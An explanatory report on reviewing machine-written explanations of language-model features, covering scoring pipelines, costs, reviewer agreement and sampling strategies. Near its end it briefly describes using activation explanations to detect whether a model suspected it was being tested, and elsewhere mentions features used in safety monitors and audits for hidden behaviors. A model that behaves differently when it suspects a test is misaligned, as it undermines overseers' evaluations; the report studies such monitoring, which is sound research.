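# Allocating human review among millions of automatically explained model features

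## Explained features, their number, and the cost of checking them

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, the features inside other language models. A feature is a single neuron, or a direction found by a separate small network, whose activity researchers treat as standing for something, such as the Chinese language, a legal citation, or the word "stop" in a certain setting. One language model, the explainer, writes a short explanation of what each feature responds to or causes. Another, the scorer, tests that explanation on further passages of text. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies usually had people inspect around a hundred features, while the models under study had 16,384 to 262,144.

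Researchers use explained features to look for hidden behavior in a model, to sort training data and to change what a model writes. A wrong explanation can spoil any of these uses. People can't check a million explanations against the evidence, so someone has to choose which ones they will check.

### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 entries. Each layer also contains neurons. A neuron computes one number from the incoming activations, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the list passed to the next layer.

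Researchers first tried to interpret individual neurons, and many looked hopeless. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. If that is right, the meaningful units are directions, which are particular weighted combinations of activations, and researchers have to search for them.

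A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the searching. It is a small network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as follows:

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the model's list of activations for one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list f(x), with one entry per feature, and the function σ sets nearly all of the entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds x from the few that remain: it multiplies each by that feature's own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

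‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f(x))

The total rises when the copy of x is less accurate and when more features are active. The constant λ sets how heavily active features are penalized relative to copying errors. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features and keep only the largest entries. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned.

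The procedure produces a dictionary of numbered directions without assigning them meanings, and there is no answer key for checking a meaning that someone proposes later. Some entries are still useful. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a model that slipped into Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. The team ranked features by their activity on the faulty answer and found that feature 6159 was strongly active and tracked Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained.

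Published dictionaries are now so large that a single very wide one can hold a million features, and a full set for one model can hold several million. Gemma Scope 2 covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features on every layer, and of up to 1 million on four chosen layers of each model. Among the single-layer tools, only the SAEs on the residual stream, the running list of activations that passes from layer to layer, reach 1 million features. The model card, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. *Qwen-Scope* has narrower dictionaries, from 32,000 to 128,000 features, but one for every layer of seven models. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers with about 80,000 features each, so explaining the whole model would take over 5 million explanations, and twice that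 for both of the sparsity settings that the team released.

### The return to neurons

During 2026 several groups went back to explaining neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, which removed one of the reasons for training a dictionary. In October Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on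 the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which made this an easy test.

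*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when the prompt concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's existing automatic description covers only when it is active and does not mention John. A reviewer who checked that description only against passages that activate the neuron could approve it without learning that the neuron promotes "John".

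Neurons are also convenient because they are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automatic descriptions and used them to detect harmful text, steer models and help an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

However, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that explanations of neurons scored well below explanations of SAE features, even when they kept only the most active neurons on each token. They used older models and a simpler way of writing explanations than Goodfire's agents, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The dispute matters little for allocating review, because either unit produces a very long list of machine-written explanations.

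### How a feature gets its explanation

Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline whose scores later tools, DECODE among them, have taken over. It has three steps.

The pipeline first runs the model over a sample of 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256, and records where each feature is active. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. At the same rate, a dictionary of a million features would include 150,000 with no examples to explain. The share of features that are never active depends heavily on the choice of text, and it fell to 1% with a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

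To explain each feature, the pipeline selects 40 activating contexts, which are 32-token passages in which the feature is active on at least one token. It marks the active tokens, lists how strongly the feature responded to each, and prompts the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the whole set to describe the pattern concisely. One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its explanation refers to "directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal, or shift".

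The explanation depends on which passages are selected. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activity, the explanations were specific but failed on weaker activations. Passages from the whole range gave explanations that covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. The explanation also depends on the model that writes it. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows two explanations for one feature of Gemma-3-12B. A Gemini model wrote "categories and types", while OpenAI's o4-mini described prominent countable nouns in formal or technical prose. A reviewer might accept one, both or neither.

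In the last step, a scorer receives the explanation and a fresh set of passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature in their main comparisons. They spread the activating passages evenly from the weakest tenth of activations to the strongest.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives an example that helps distinguish the scores. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation can be too broad (the word "stop") or too narrow ("stop" after "don't").

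The detection score measures how well a scorer, given the explanation, distinguishes whole passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. If half of the feature's activity follows "don't" and half follows "won't", a scorer using the narrow explanation recognizes 50 of the 100 activating passages and correctly rejects all 100 of the others, for a score of 150/200, or 0.75. With the broad explanation, it recognizes all 100 activating passages and makes almost no mistakes on the others, because a random passage seldom contains "stop". The score is close to 1, even though the explanation wrongly predicts that the feature activates on phrases such as "bus stop". EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages give only a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad.

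The fuzzing score works on single tokens. The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and has to tell correct marks from incorrect ones. In "please don't stop singing", a mark on "stop" is correct and a mark on "singing" is not. A third explanation, "requests and refusals with a negative", would help the scorer find many of the right passages, so its detection score could be respectable. But it gives little help in choosing between "don't" and "stop", so its fuzzing score would be lower. An explanation that names the right token but ignores its context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, which is why Paulo and colleagues advise using both scores.

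The simulation score is older and more demanding. The scorer predicts how active the feature will be on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values. Suppose the true activations on "please / don't / stop / singing" are 0, 0, 8, 0. A scorer with a good explanation might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, which gives a correlation of 1 because correlation doesn't depend on scale. With the vague explanation about negatives, it might predict 0, 5, 5, 0, and the correlation falls to 0.58. Researchers have usually computed simulation scores on passages where the feature is active, so the broad explanation again avoids a low score, because any "stop" in those passages tends to be one on which the feature is active.

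All three scores test what a feature responds to, but some features are easier to understand by what they cause. Paulo and colleagues describe one that leads the model to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For such cases, they built an intervention score, which measures whether the explanation fits the text a model writes when someone alters the feature.

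### What the machines cost and what people cost

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs $200 per million features, or $20 per 100,000. Scoring costs far more because each score requires many more passages. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, they estimate $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs $18,700, or $3,600 in a cheaper form that requires a kind of access providers of the leading closed models did not offer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, detection costs about $5,500.

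These prices were published in 2025 and are for models already on sale in the summer of 2024, so they give only an order of magnitude. The $200 also looks low. Forty contexts of 32 tokens make 1,280 tokens, which alone would cost about $440 per million features at the token price implied by the detection figure. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama 70B, the difference between $200 and $440 hardly affects the total, since scoring makes up nearly all of it.

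From here on, the example is a dictionary of 1,000,000 features and a budget of 1,000 human reviews. Each feature has an explanation and detection and fuzzing scores. Based on figures from Paulo and colleagues, the machine work costs $200 + $5,880 + $6,760 = $12,840, or about 1.3 cents per feature.

Kim and colleagues measured how long people take to review a feature's explanations. Three interpretability researchers, each using a purpose-built display of passages, explanations and scores, took between 0.75 and 0.93 minutes per feature to judge whether the explanations fitted. When the explanations did not fit, working out why took another 0.83 to 1.08 minutes. A member of the team later reviewed 233 features with a language model's written reasoning at hand, which took about eight hours, or roughly two minutes each. Two minutes is the better figure for planning, because the three researchers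 had to finish the whole exercise in about two hours. That figure is still for reviewers who know the field and have a good display. Anyone who also runs experiments on the model will need longer, possibly close to ten minutes per feature.

| Minutes per review | 1,000 features | 1,000,000 features | Cost of 1,000 reviews at $70 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (average of the three experts' quick judgments) | 14 hours | 13,800 hours | $970 |
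| 2 (slower reference set; used from here on) | 33 hours | 33,300 hours | $2,300 |
| 10 (earlier assumption) | 167 hours | 167,000 hours | $11,700 |

At two minutes per review and the hourly rate Kim and colleagues paid their experts, checking the whole dictionary would take one person about 18 years of full-time work and cost $2.3 million, some 180 times the machine bill. The budgeted 1,000 reviews take less than a week and cost under a fifth of the machine bill, so a group that can afford to score a million features can probably afford more reviews. But ten times the budget would still leave 99% of the explanations unread, and faster reviewing would not reduce that share much.

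There are three basic ways to choose the 1,000. Random selection gives every feature a chance of review that is fixed before sampling, called its inclusion probability, so that the reviewed features can represent the rest. Selection by risk picks the features whose explanations would do the most harm if wrong. Selection by uncertainty picks those whose explanations are most in doubt based on the automatic evidence, for instance because the scores are middling or two explainers disagree.

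## Setting the goal of the review and the form of a single check

A team that can do 1,000 reviews has to decide what they are for before it chooses whether to select features at random, by risk or by uncertainty, because different goals call for reviewing different features. The team may want to estimate how many of the million explanations are wrong, catch the errors that could do damage, correct the explanations that people use most, or collect verdicts to train a scorer that judges the rest.

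### Four goals, four quantities

Let the features be numbered from 1 to N, where N is 1,000,000. Let D_i be 1 if the explanation of feature i has a defect and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows D_i before the review, so let p_i be the team's best estimate of the probability that D_i is 1. Let S be the set of 1,000 features that the team reviews.

A team that wants to know the share of defects in the dictionary is estimating

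θ = (1/N) · Σ D_i, summed over all N features

and should minimize the expected squared error of its estimate, E[(θ̂ − θ)²]. Every feature has the same weight in θ, so the selection has to represent the features that nobody has ever looked up.

A team looking for harmful defects should maximize Σ h_i · p_i over the features in S, where h_i is the harm that would follow if people kept believing a wrong explanation of feature i.

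A team that wants to repair explanations should maximize Σ u_i · p_i · r_i over S, where u_i is how often people consult the explanation and r_i is the chance that a reviewer who finds a defect can write a better one. An explanation that people consult often can matter a great deal for this goal even if each mistake does little harm. A defect that nobody can repair adds nothing to the sum, though a team worried about harm would still gain by withdrawing the explanation.

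Finally, a team collecting verdicts for a scorer should minimize the scorer's average error on the 999,000 features outside S. A verdict helps most when the team could not have guessed it and when it carries over to many similar features. The team also needs verdicts from every part of the score range, including explanations that are almost certainly fine, to calibrate the scorer. Calibration means adjusting the scorer's probabilities so that, for example, one in five of the explanations rated at 20% has a defect.

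The table applies these rules to three features with invented numbers. The last column is a crude measure of how useful a verdict would be for training a scorer. It multiplies the number of similar features, m_i, by p_i(1 − p_i), which is largest when the two possible verdicts are equally likely.

| Feature | p | h | u | r | m | Harm: h·p | Repair: u·p·r | Scorer: m·p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
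| "Deception", used in a safety monitor | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | **100** | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| "Chinese text", used to filter data | 0.05 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | **90** | 2.4 |
| "Technical terms", middling scores | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | **1,250** |

Each of the three features comes first under a different goal, and for estimating θ they are interchangeable. The goals also conflict at full scale. Suppose 100 of the million features feed a safety monitor. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average, so it would very likely miss them all. If the team instead reviews exactly those 100 and finds 30 defects, it learns a lot about its monitor but almost nothing about the other 999,900 features. A team with several goals therefore has to divide its budget, and it should record how it chose each feature so that a verdict can be used for more than one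 goal.

### What counts as a defect

Reviewers need a single definition of a defect before they start. A workable one is that an explanation is defective if a person who relied on it would often be wrong about when the feature is active. Where people use the explanation to alter the model, it is also defective if they would often be wrong about what the feature causes. The table shows four common kinds of defect, using the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" as an example.

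| Defect | Example | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | The word "stop" | Inactive passages with "bus stop" |
| Too narrow | "Stop" after "don't" | Active passages with "won't" |
| Right about inputs, wrong about effects | "Stop" after a negative; makes the model refuse requests | Text the model writes when someone strengthens the feature |
| Vague | Common words in informal sentences | None, because hardly any passage could count against it |

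Precision and recall help measure how broad an explanation is. Precision is the share of passages matching the explanation on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of active passages that match. An explanation that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured both in *RouterInterp* for explanations of experts, the subnetworks among which some language models divide their tokens. Explanations written from common pairs of neighboring tokens had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.59. Those written from whole passages were broader, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.81.

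Excess breadth is the harder of the two to notice. Paulo and colleagues estimate that each feature's activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. Suppose a feature is active on 0.01% of passages, and its explanation fits all of those plus another 0.09%. The feature is then inactive on nine out of ten passages that match the explanation. But 100 random inactive passages would contain only 0.09 of these false matches on average, so a reviewer would usually see none and approve the explanation. Reviewers therefore need near misses, which are inactive passages that closely resemble active ones.

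An explanation can also describe a feature's inputs accurately and still mislead someone who wants to steer the model. The neuron that promotes "John" had such an explanation. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the usual scores did not capture how well an explanation predicts the effect of altering a neuron. A team that uses features only to sort text can ignore this defect, so reviewers should give a separate verdict on effects.

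Vague explanations can look adequate on a badly designed test. Lasy and colleagues use the F1 score, which is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). They point out that labelling every passage "active" earns 0.67 if half the passages are active, and 0.26 if 15% are. The judging instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) include a caution about words such as "things", "important words" and "context words".

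People write vague labels too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzed a published set of human annotations averaging three words each. It found that 82.1% of features shared their annotation with at least one other feature, and 40.3% with nine or more. After reading an annotation, a person was still about as uncertain as if they were choosing among seven features. A shared annotation can still be true, but a reviewer should call an explanation vague when it gives no way to tell which passages it rules out.

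Some features have no clear pattern, so a vague explanation of them may be accurate. Lasy and colleagues instruct their explainer to say when it finds no clear pattern, and they count inventing a specific one as a failure. The review form therefore needs a separate answer for "no clear pattern", because without it reviewers will record a fault of the dictionary as a fault of the explainer.

### One check, step by step

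The following procedure combines practices from several recent studies. The numbers of passages are a suggestion.

1. Software draws ten active passages, two from each fifth of the range between the weakest and the strongest activation. It adds five random inactive passages and five near misses. None of the 20 comes from the text that the explainer saw.
2. The reviewer reads the passages, with the active tokens marked, and writes a one-sentence description without seeing the machine's.
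3. The software shows the machine's explanation. The reviewer marks every passage on which it would have misled a reader.
4. The reviewer gives a verdict from 0 to 4 and names the kind of defect, if there is one.
5. If anyone plans to steer the model with the feature, the reviewer compares text that the model wrote with and without the alteration, and gives a second verdict on effects.
6. For about 100 of the 1,000 features, another reviewer repeats the whole check on the same passages without seeing the earlier verdict.

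*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a practical way to find near misses by taking passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Passages that contain the same word in a different context also work as near misses and are easier to collect. The study uses separate articles for explaining and testing.

For the verdict, 4 can mean that the explanation fits all 20 passages, 3 that it fails on one or two, 2 that it captures only part of the pattern, 1 that it is mostly wrong, and 0 that it is wrong throughout or too vague to test. A verdict of 2 or less counts as a defect. The team has to fix this threshold in advance, because two teams with different thresholds could agree on every rating and still report very different shares of defects. Lasy and colleagues rate how well a passage matches an explanation from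 0 to 4, and count a "plausible but ambiguous" 2 as a match. In *From Input to Output* (2026), people rate explanations out of five, and only a 4 or a 5 passes.

Ten active passages are enough to expose a large gap in an explanation but not a small one. If an explanation fails on 30% of active passages, the chance of at least one failure among the ten is 97%. If it fails on 10%, the chance is 65%.

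Twenty passages of 32 tokens are about 480 words, which take two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Reviewers also have to read the written description and give a verdict, so unless they skim, three minutes per feature is more realistic than the two minutes used for planning so far. At that rate, the 1,000 reviews would take 50 hours and cost $3,500.

### How far reviewers agree

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) set an early standard for blind scoring. One of its authors scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric covered the annotator's confidence, the fit with the activations, the fit with the feature's effects on output, and specificity. Out of a possible 14, the median neuron interval scored 0 and the median feature interval scored 12. The intervals covered the whole activation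 range, which avoided the common mistake of scoring only the strongest examples. But the annotator judged how interpretable the units were, not whether a machine's explanation was right, and with only one annotator the study couldn't measure agreement between annotators.

Lasy and colleagues used two. They took 25 experts from one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and six passages for each, which made 150 pairs of explanation and passage. Two people independently judged whether the passage matched the explanation. They gave the same answer on 80.7% of the pairs. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, and Cohen's kappa removes it:

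κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall habits but answered at random. Lasy and colleagues report κ = 0.487, which implies that p_e was about 0.62. The raters thus achieved roughly half of the agreement that chance had left open. The figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.165 over repeated resampling. The explanations were also unusually hard to apply, since a single one could list several unrelated patterns. (The raters agreed slightly more often with the language-model scorer than with each other.)

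Agreement was much higher in *From Input to Output*, where two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 features. Their ratings of overall plausibility differed by at most one point for 92.5% of the features, and the weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.841. They also classified how each feature's inputs related to its effects, as "Equivalent", "Shift" or "Break", and agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576. People seem to find it easier to judge how good an explanation is than how a feature's inputs and effects are connected, so verdicts on effects need a second reading more often.

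Other studies tested how well people could use an explanation. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators saw an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, and had to pick the text that activated the feature. With the best explanations, they were right on an average of 43.67 of 50 features, where guessing would give 25. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the averaged answers of five medical experts were right for 27 of 30 passages, but the features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. Neither study can separate the reader's mistakes from the explanation's defects, but they suggest an error rate of around 10% even when people read a good explanation carefully.

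Raw agreement is almost meaningless when defects are rare. Two reviewers who each flag a random 10% of explanations will agree on 82% of them, because both will approve most of the list. If 10% of explanations are defective, a random sample of 100 for second review would also include only about ten defects. The team can learn more by sampling 50 features that the first reviewer flagged and 50 that they approved. The second reviewer should not know which are which, and the team must weight the two groups by their shares of the first reviewer's full list when it calculates overall agreement.

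### Rare defects and planted ones

Reviewers who see one sound explanation after another may start to miss the bad ones. Psychologists have studied this as the low-prevalence effect in visual search, the task of finding a target among distractors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from distractors did not change significantly. In individual experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

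Reading explanations differs from searching an image, and the bias could even be in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people put more borderline cases in it. Reviewing explanations is also a classification task, usually without feedback, so reviewers might start to flag trivial faults. The team has to measure both kinds of error.

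Planting cases with known answers does this. In airport security, software similarly projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterward. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also improve the search for real ones. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised the detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When people searched for two kinds of target and all the planted ones were of one kind, they became no better at finding the other.

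For explanations, this means planting all four kinds of defect. A reviewer who often sees overly broad explanations may get better at spotting them without getting better at spotting wrong claims about effects. A colleague can create the defects by taking explanations that two reviewers have approved and dropping a condition, adding one, changing the stated effect, or substituting a catch-all phrase. The planted defects should be as subtle as real ones, or the reviewers will look more reliable than they are.

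Suppose the team mixes in 100 planted defects and 100 explanations known to be sound. The reviewers catch 70 of the planted defects and wrongly flag 5 of the sound explanations. Among the 1,000 real features, they flag 115. The flagged share has two parts:

flagged share = θ · (share of defects caught) + (1 − θ) · (share of sound explanations flagged)

0.115 = θ · 0.70 + (1 − θ) · 0.05

The solution is θ = 0.10, or about 100 real defects. The reviewers found 70 of them, missed 30, and wrongly flagged 45 sound explanations. The uncorrected figure of 11.5% is close to the true rate only because these two kinds of error nearly cancel, and about four in ten of the flagged features have sound explanations. The correction assumes that reviewers catch real defects as often as planted ones.

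At three minutes each, these 200 planted cases and the 100 second readings add 15 hours to the review of the 1,000 features. Other ways to reduce misses have a weaker record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including having two people search together and making searchers slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, so shorter sessions may be worth trying.

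### Why the machine's explanation comes second

A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation before the passages tends to find support for it in them. In the closest parallel, a text annotation study called *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled quotes from community conversations with themes, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. They felt more confident but worked no faster. The model's measured accuracy also rose when these labels served as the correct answers. Likewise, if reviewers of explanations defer to the explainer, the dictionary will appear to have fewer defects than it does.

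Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. People reviewing explanations of model features also see a run of good explanations before each bad one.

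People are less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice if they make their own judgment before seeing it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers to see AI advice before or after judging a classroom scenario themselves. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the others. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2%, though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a looser arrangement, in which 80 people comparing pairs of faces saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer was always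 shown. They did worse on pairs the AI got right and somewhat better, though not significantly, on pairs it got wrong. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, so there were few wrong answers on which to detect a benefit.

Reviewers should still see the machine's explanation after writing their own, both to judge it and because it may point to something they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes an annotation project that showed people the model's answer only after they had given their own, and the model sometimes found examples they had overlooked. When the two descriptions differ, the reviewer should therefore look at the passages again before treating the difference as a defect.

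### The unit of review

So far, the unit of review has been one feature with one explanation, and it remains so for the million-feature example. But a large dictionary can contain groups of near-duplicates, and a team may prefer to check one member and apply the verdict to the rest. This works only if the features behave alike. In the annotations that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examined, features with the same label were often in different layers and so could not have been the same feature. The team should group features by the passages on which they are active, not by the wording of their explanations, and check at least two members of each group.

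Grouping also changes how the team counts defects. If 1,000 near-duplicates of a punctuation feature share the same wrong explanation, the team counts one defect by group or 1,000 by feature. It can use the group count to work out how many separate repairs it needs, and the feature count to work out how often a person who looks up a random feature will be misled.

Some newer tools have no dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. This method produces a separate explanation, several sentences long, for the activation at any token of any text. A team therefore has no fixed list of a million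 items to sample from and has to define one, such as every token that the model wrote in a given set of conversations.

Reviewers should judge each statement in an explanation separately and note whether it concerns a theme or a detail, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Reviewers can check statements about the text by reading it, but not statements that attribute suspicions or intentions to the model. Statements that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true, so reviewers also need to see the neighboring explanations. Explanations from the same sentence can repeat each other, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

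Error rates also depend on the unit being judged. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automatic grader read the explanations at 50 random tokens of each conversation. They flagged the conversation if any of the 50 mentioned a test. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. If the remaining 3% were all false alarms, and independent of each other, the rule would flag 78% of conversations in which the model suspected nothing. In practice it flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests, so false alarms must have been much rarer than that.

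## How often automatic explanations and their scores are wrong

The team in the running example has a detection score and a fuzzing score for each of its million explanations, but these scores aren't reliable enough for it to spend all 1,000 reviews on the lowest-scoring features and trust the rest. That would require wrong explanations to get low scores, the scores to agree with human verdicts, and a second run of the pipeline to give roughly the same results. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, and none holds well enough.

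### High scores on wrong explanations

In 2023 OpenAI published explanations of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and produced a simulation score for each. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had a score of at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited a random 300 of these.

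The researchers read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation names and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. The neurons were active on 64% of them (the precision). To test the second half, they collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. It did in 50% of cases (the recall). One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for color words, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

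The explanations still had an average F1 score of 0.56, while explanations assigned to neurons at random scored 0. But someone who relied on them would often have been wrong, even though these were the explanations with the highest scores.

Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how this can happen. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score used ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share q of all passages does, the chance of that is

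1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If "2001" appears in one passage out of 1,000, the explanation would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. A test that took half of its examples from each year would give it a precision of 0.50.

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so a team couldn't have used the scores to find the better explanations within this group. But every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation tends to shrink when one quantity hardly varies, so the scores could still be useful over their whole range.

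The audit also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their explanations suggested. For example, GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with its activation for a different year should change the answer to match. The researchers found no evidence of such effects, though a single neuron may contribute too little to change an answer.

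### What 95% accuracy means for a rarely active feature

Explanations have improved since then. A judge model could predict a neuron's firing with 95% accuracy from descriptions written by Goodfire's AI agents. Tigges and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, a model used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. In the second, a model used the description to write new text, and the neurons fired more strongly on it than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This test resembles the precision test that explanations for GPT-2 XL often failed.

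The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, even apart from the random comparison passages. It measures how often the judge is right about passages in the test. Someone using a description to find a feature's activity in ordinary text needs to know how often a predicted firing is real, which depends on how rare the activity is.

Sensitivity is the share of active passages that the judge recognizes, and specificity is the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Suppose both are 95%, and the feature is active on 0.01% of passages, the upper limit that Paulo and colleagues gave for SAE features. A million passages then include 100 active ones, and the judge recognizes 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 passages. The share of its predictions that are right is

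95 / (95 + 49,995) = 0.19%

About one predicted firing in 500 is real. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, always with a sensitivity of 95%.

| Share of passages that are active | Real firings among predicted ones, specificity 95% | Real firings among predicted ones, specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test) | 95% | 99.99% |
| 3% | 37% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 49% |

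The middle row is closer to the case of a neuron, because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations. Sparse SAE features are much harder to judge. For even half of the predicted firings to be real, the judge can wrongly flag only about one inactive passage in 10,000.

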